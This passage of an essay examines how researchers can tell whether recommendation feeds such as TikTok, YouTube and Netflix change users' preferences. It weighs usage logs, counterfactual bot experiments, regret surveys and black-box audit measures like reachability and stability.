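Researchers need records that cover months to see whether people change. The Washington Post gathered TikTok viewing histories from its readers, and *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025) summarises the results for 800 American users. Light users' daily viewing rose from 32 minutes to 45 after a week, 54 after a month and 71 after five months. Heavy users stayed at around four hours a day.

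The increase in light users' minutes may not mean that the app trained them to want more of it. Some people are light users in a given week only because they are busy or on holiday, and their use would rise afterwards on any app. This probably explains much of the jump in the first week. It explains the continued rise less well, though that rise may look larger than it was because people who had given up TikTok by then were presumably less likely to donate their histories. Minutes also measure use, which can rise through habit while preferences stay the same.

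*Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) analyses logs of about a million short-video views by 10,000 volunteers. It finds a stronger and longer-lasting addiction-like pattern in them than in data from other recommendation systems, including advertising clicks on a shopping site. People shop and watch videos for different reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the recommendations.

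Liu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a person's past preferences determine which videos a system recommends and which of those she picks, and what she watches then changes both her tastes and the next recommendations. This loop is hard to study from usage logs because they record only the sequence of videos.

Some researchers compare people who follow recommendations with people who ignore them. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes two such studies, which had contrasting results. Film viewers who followed recommendations watched a wider variety of films than those who ignored them. On the Chinese shopping site Taobao, the clicks of people who followed recommendations fell increasingly into separate clusters. Recommendations may affect film viewing and shopping differently. But people choose whether to follow recommendations, and adventurous viewers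 may be more willing to try what a system suggests.

Other studies rely on a statistical model. Someone who watches a crime drama on Monday and another on Tuesday may have always liked them, or the first may have given him a taste for the second. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, estimates how much people would want each title if it weren't recommended, and lets their preferences evolve as they watch. It does not separate the two explanations for Tuesday's choice. That is reasonable for estimating what recommendations are worth to Netflix, but we would need to separate them to know whether Netflix had changed him.

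*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used bots that copied the viewing histories of real YouTube users. Four bots each watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three chose from YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules, such as always taking the top suggestion. The researchers did this for 125 histories, including many from people who watched a lot of far-right news.

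On average, the bots that followed recommendations ended up with videos that were less partisan than those the real users had watched, and the difference was largest for the most partisan users. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, at least since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. The result is good evidence that YouTube's recommendations weren't pulling viewers to extremes over those 60 videos.

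The comparison with bots shows how YouTube responds to preferences a user already has, but it is much weaker evidence about where those preferences came from. Suppose the videos a man watches average 0.20 on a scale of partisanship, and the bots' videos average 0.12. The method attributes the gap of 0.08 to his preferences. If earlier recommendations had moved him from 0.05 to 0.20 over several years, the method would still attribute the same gap to his preferences.

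### When the system has shaped the answer

We could ask people directly, but the wording matters. In the TikTok experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, far more users would pay for a shared break than preferred a world without the app. Whether people want to use something less is a separate question, and none of these questions measures whether they approve of how a system has changed them. The usage studies didn't measure that either, only thumbs ratings of conversations and opinions of tweets.

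A user's answers can easily conflict. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) describes a 35-year-old woman named Russell who spent two years watching TikTok videos about ADHD, recognised herself in them and went to a doctor. She says the diagnosis changed her life for the better, and gives TikTok part of the credit. Now she can't get the videos off her feed, and finds them increasingly strange and untrustworthy. In a survey, she would probably say she was glad she had used TikTok, but she would also say she was not happy with her feed.

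A more serious problem is that a system may shape the standards people use to judge it. As with adaptive preferences, the approval of the woman who gave up novels is weak evidence, because she would approve whether the feed had helped her discover what she enjoys or had made her lose something she cared about.

Reports of regret can also be unreliable. Many people look down on scrolling, so a user may say she regrets it to avoid disapproval, just as she might understate how much television she watches. A campaign against smartphones could increase reported regret without making anyone's life worse. It would therefore be a mistake to accept every report of regret while distrusting every report of satisfaction.

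Regret is more informative when someone repeats it in private months later and backs it up by setting limits or leaving, because it is then harder to attribute to embarrassment. Specific regret is also more informative, because we can check a claim like "I stopped seeing my sister", while "I'm on my phone too much" may only repeat what everyone says. The Claude study could detect regret only within a single conversation, so we can't tell from it whether the people who wrote "it wasn't me" still felt that way the following week.

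If most new users said they would hate to lose interest in reading, and most long-term users had lost interest and didn't mind, we would have reason to suspect that the feed had changed the long-term users' standards. This wouldn't show which group was right, since, as Harman argued, people can reasonably be glad of a change they had been right to want to avoid.

The comparison can also mislead, because unhappy users leave. Suppose 100 people join a feed and 40 soon regret it. Over the next year, 20 of those 40 quit, and nobody changes their mind. Of the 80 who remain, 20 regret joining, so the rate of regret has fallen from 40% to 25%, and it would look as if some people had stopped regretting it. To avoid this, researchers would have to question the same people when they join and again later, including those who have left.

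They could also check answers against evidence the feed is less able to influence. If a user says that she sleeps well and sees her friends often, her phone's sleep records and her friends can confirm it. This would help identify users who are satisfied despite some other loss, but not someone who has lost only a taste for novels.

### Asking what the system would have recommended

An audit can test the software instead of relying on users' opinions. Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, argue that we can't judge a recommender only by what it shows. Someone who watches only dog videos, even when offered others, will get a narrow feed that may suit him well. They propose asking how the recommendations would change if the data were different. An auditor can do this without seeing the code if she can feed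 in altered data and observe the output.

One of their measures is reachability. The auditor picks an item and a budget, which is the number of entries in the user's record that may be changed. Reachability is the highest probability, across all permitted changes, that the system will recommend the item. Suppose the woman's feed has a 1% chance of showing her a talk about novels next. If changing five of her ratings could raise this to at most 30%, the talk's reachability is 30% for a budget of five. If no five changes could raise it above 2%, the talk is nearly inaccessible to her through the feed.

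Their other measure, stability, tracks whether her recommendations change when other people's records are altered and hers is not. If altering a few strangers' data could switch her next recommendation from a recipe to a political rant, her feed depends on them too much, and a small organised group could exploit that.

For *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) created TikTok accounts that each watched every video on one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting) and skipped the rest. They then copied each account's viewing history onto new accounts, which TikTok treated as indistinguishable. Some of the copies then skipped every video, while others marked videos on the topic as "Not Interested", an option users can find only by opening the share menu or holding a finger on the video.

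Both methods reduced the unwanted topic, and pressing the button usually worked better than skipping. Russell had been trying to get rid of the ADHD videos by scrolling past them, so she may have been using the weaker method. When some of the accounts began watching the topic again, it soon filled many of their feeds, more often for cooking and fitness than for betting. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. That word seems right for a person trying to give something up, but the same response would serve someone whose interest in cooking had returned. TikTok can't easily use what people watch to tell these two cases apart.

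Akpinar and colleagues' audit measures cover only the next recommendation, though preferences presumably shift over hundreds of them. The researchers leave for future work how a change at one moment affects later ones, and how a change to one user's history affects other users. A more basic limitation is that these audits test how the software responds to changed data, while studying harm requires changing the software and observing what happens to the person using it.

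The woman's feed could therefore score very well on reachability even if it had turned her away from books. Changing five ratings might be enough to get the talk about novels recommended, but she no longer wants to see it and will never change them. We would learn from the audit only that she could get such recommendations again if she ever wanted them.
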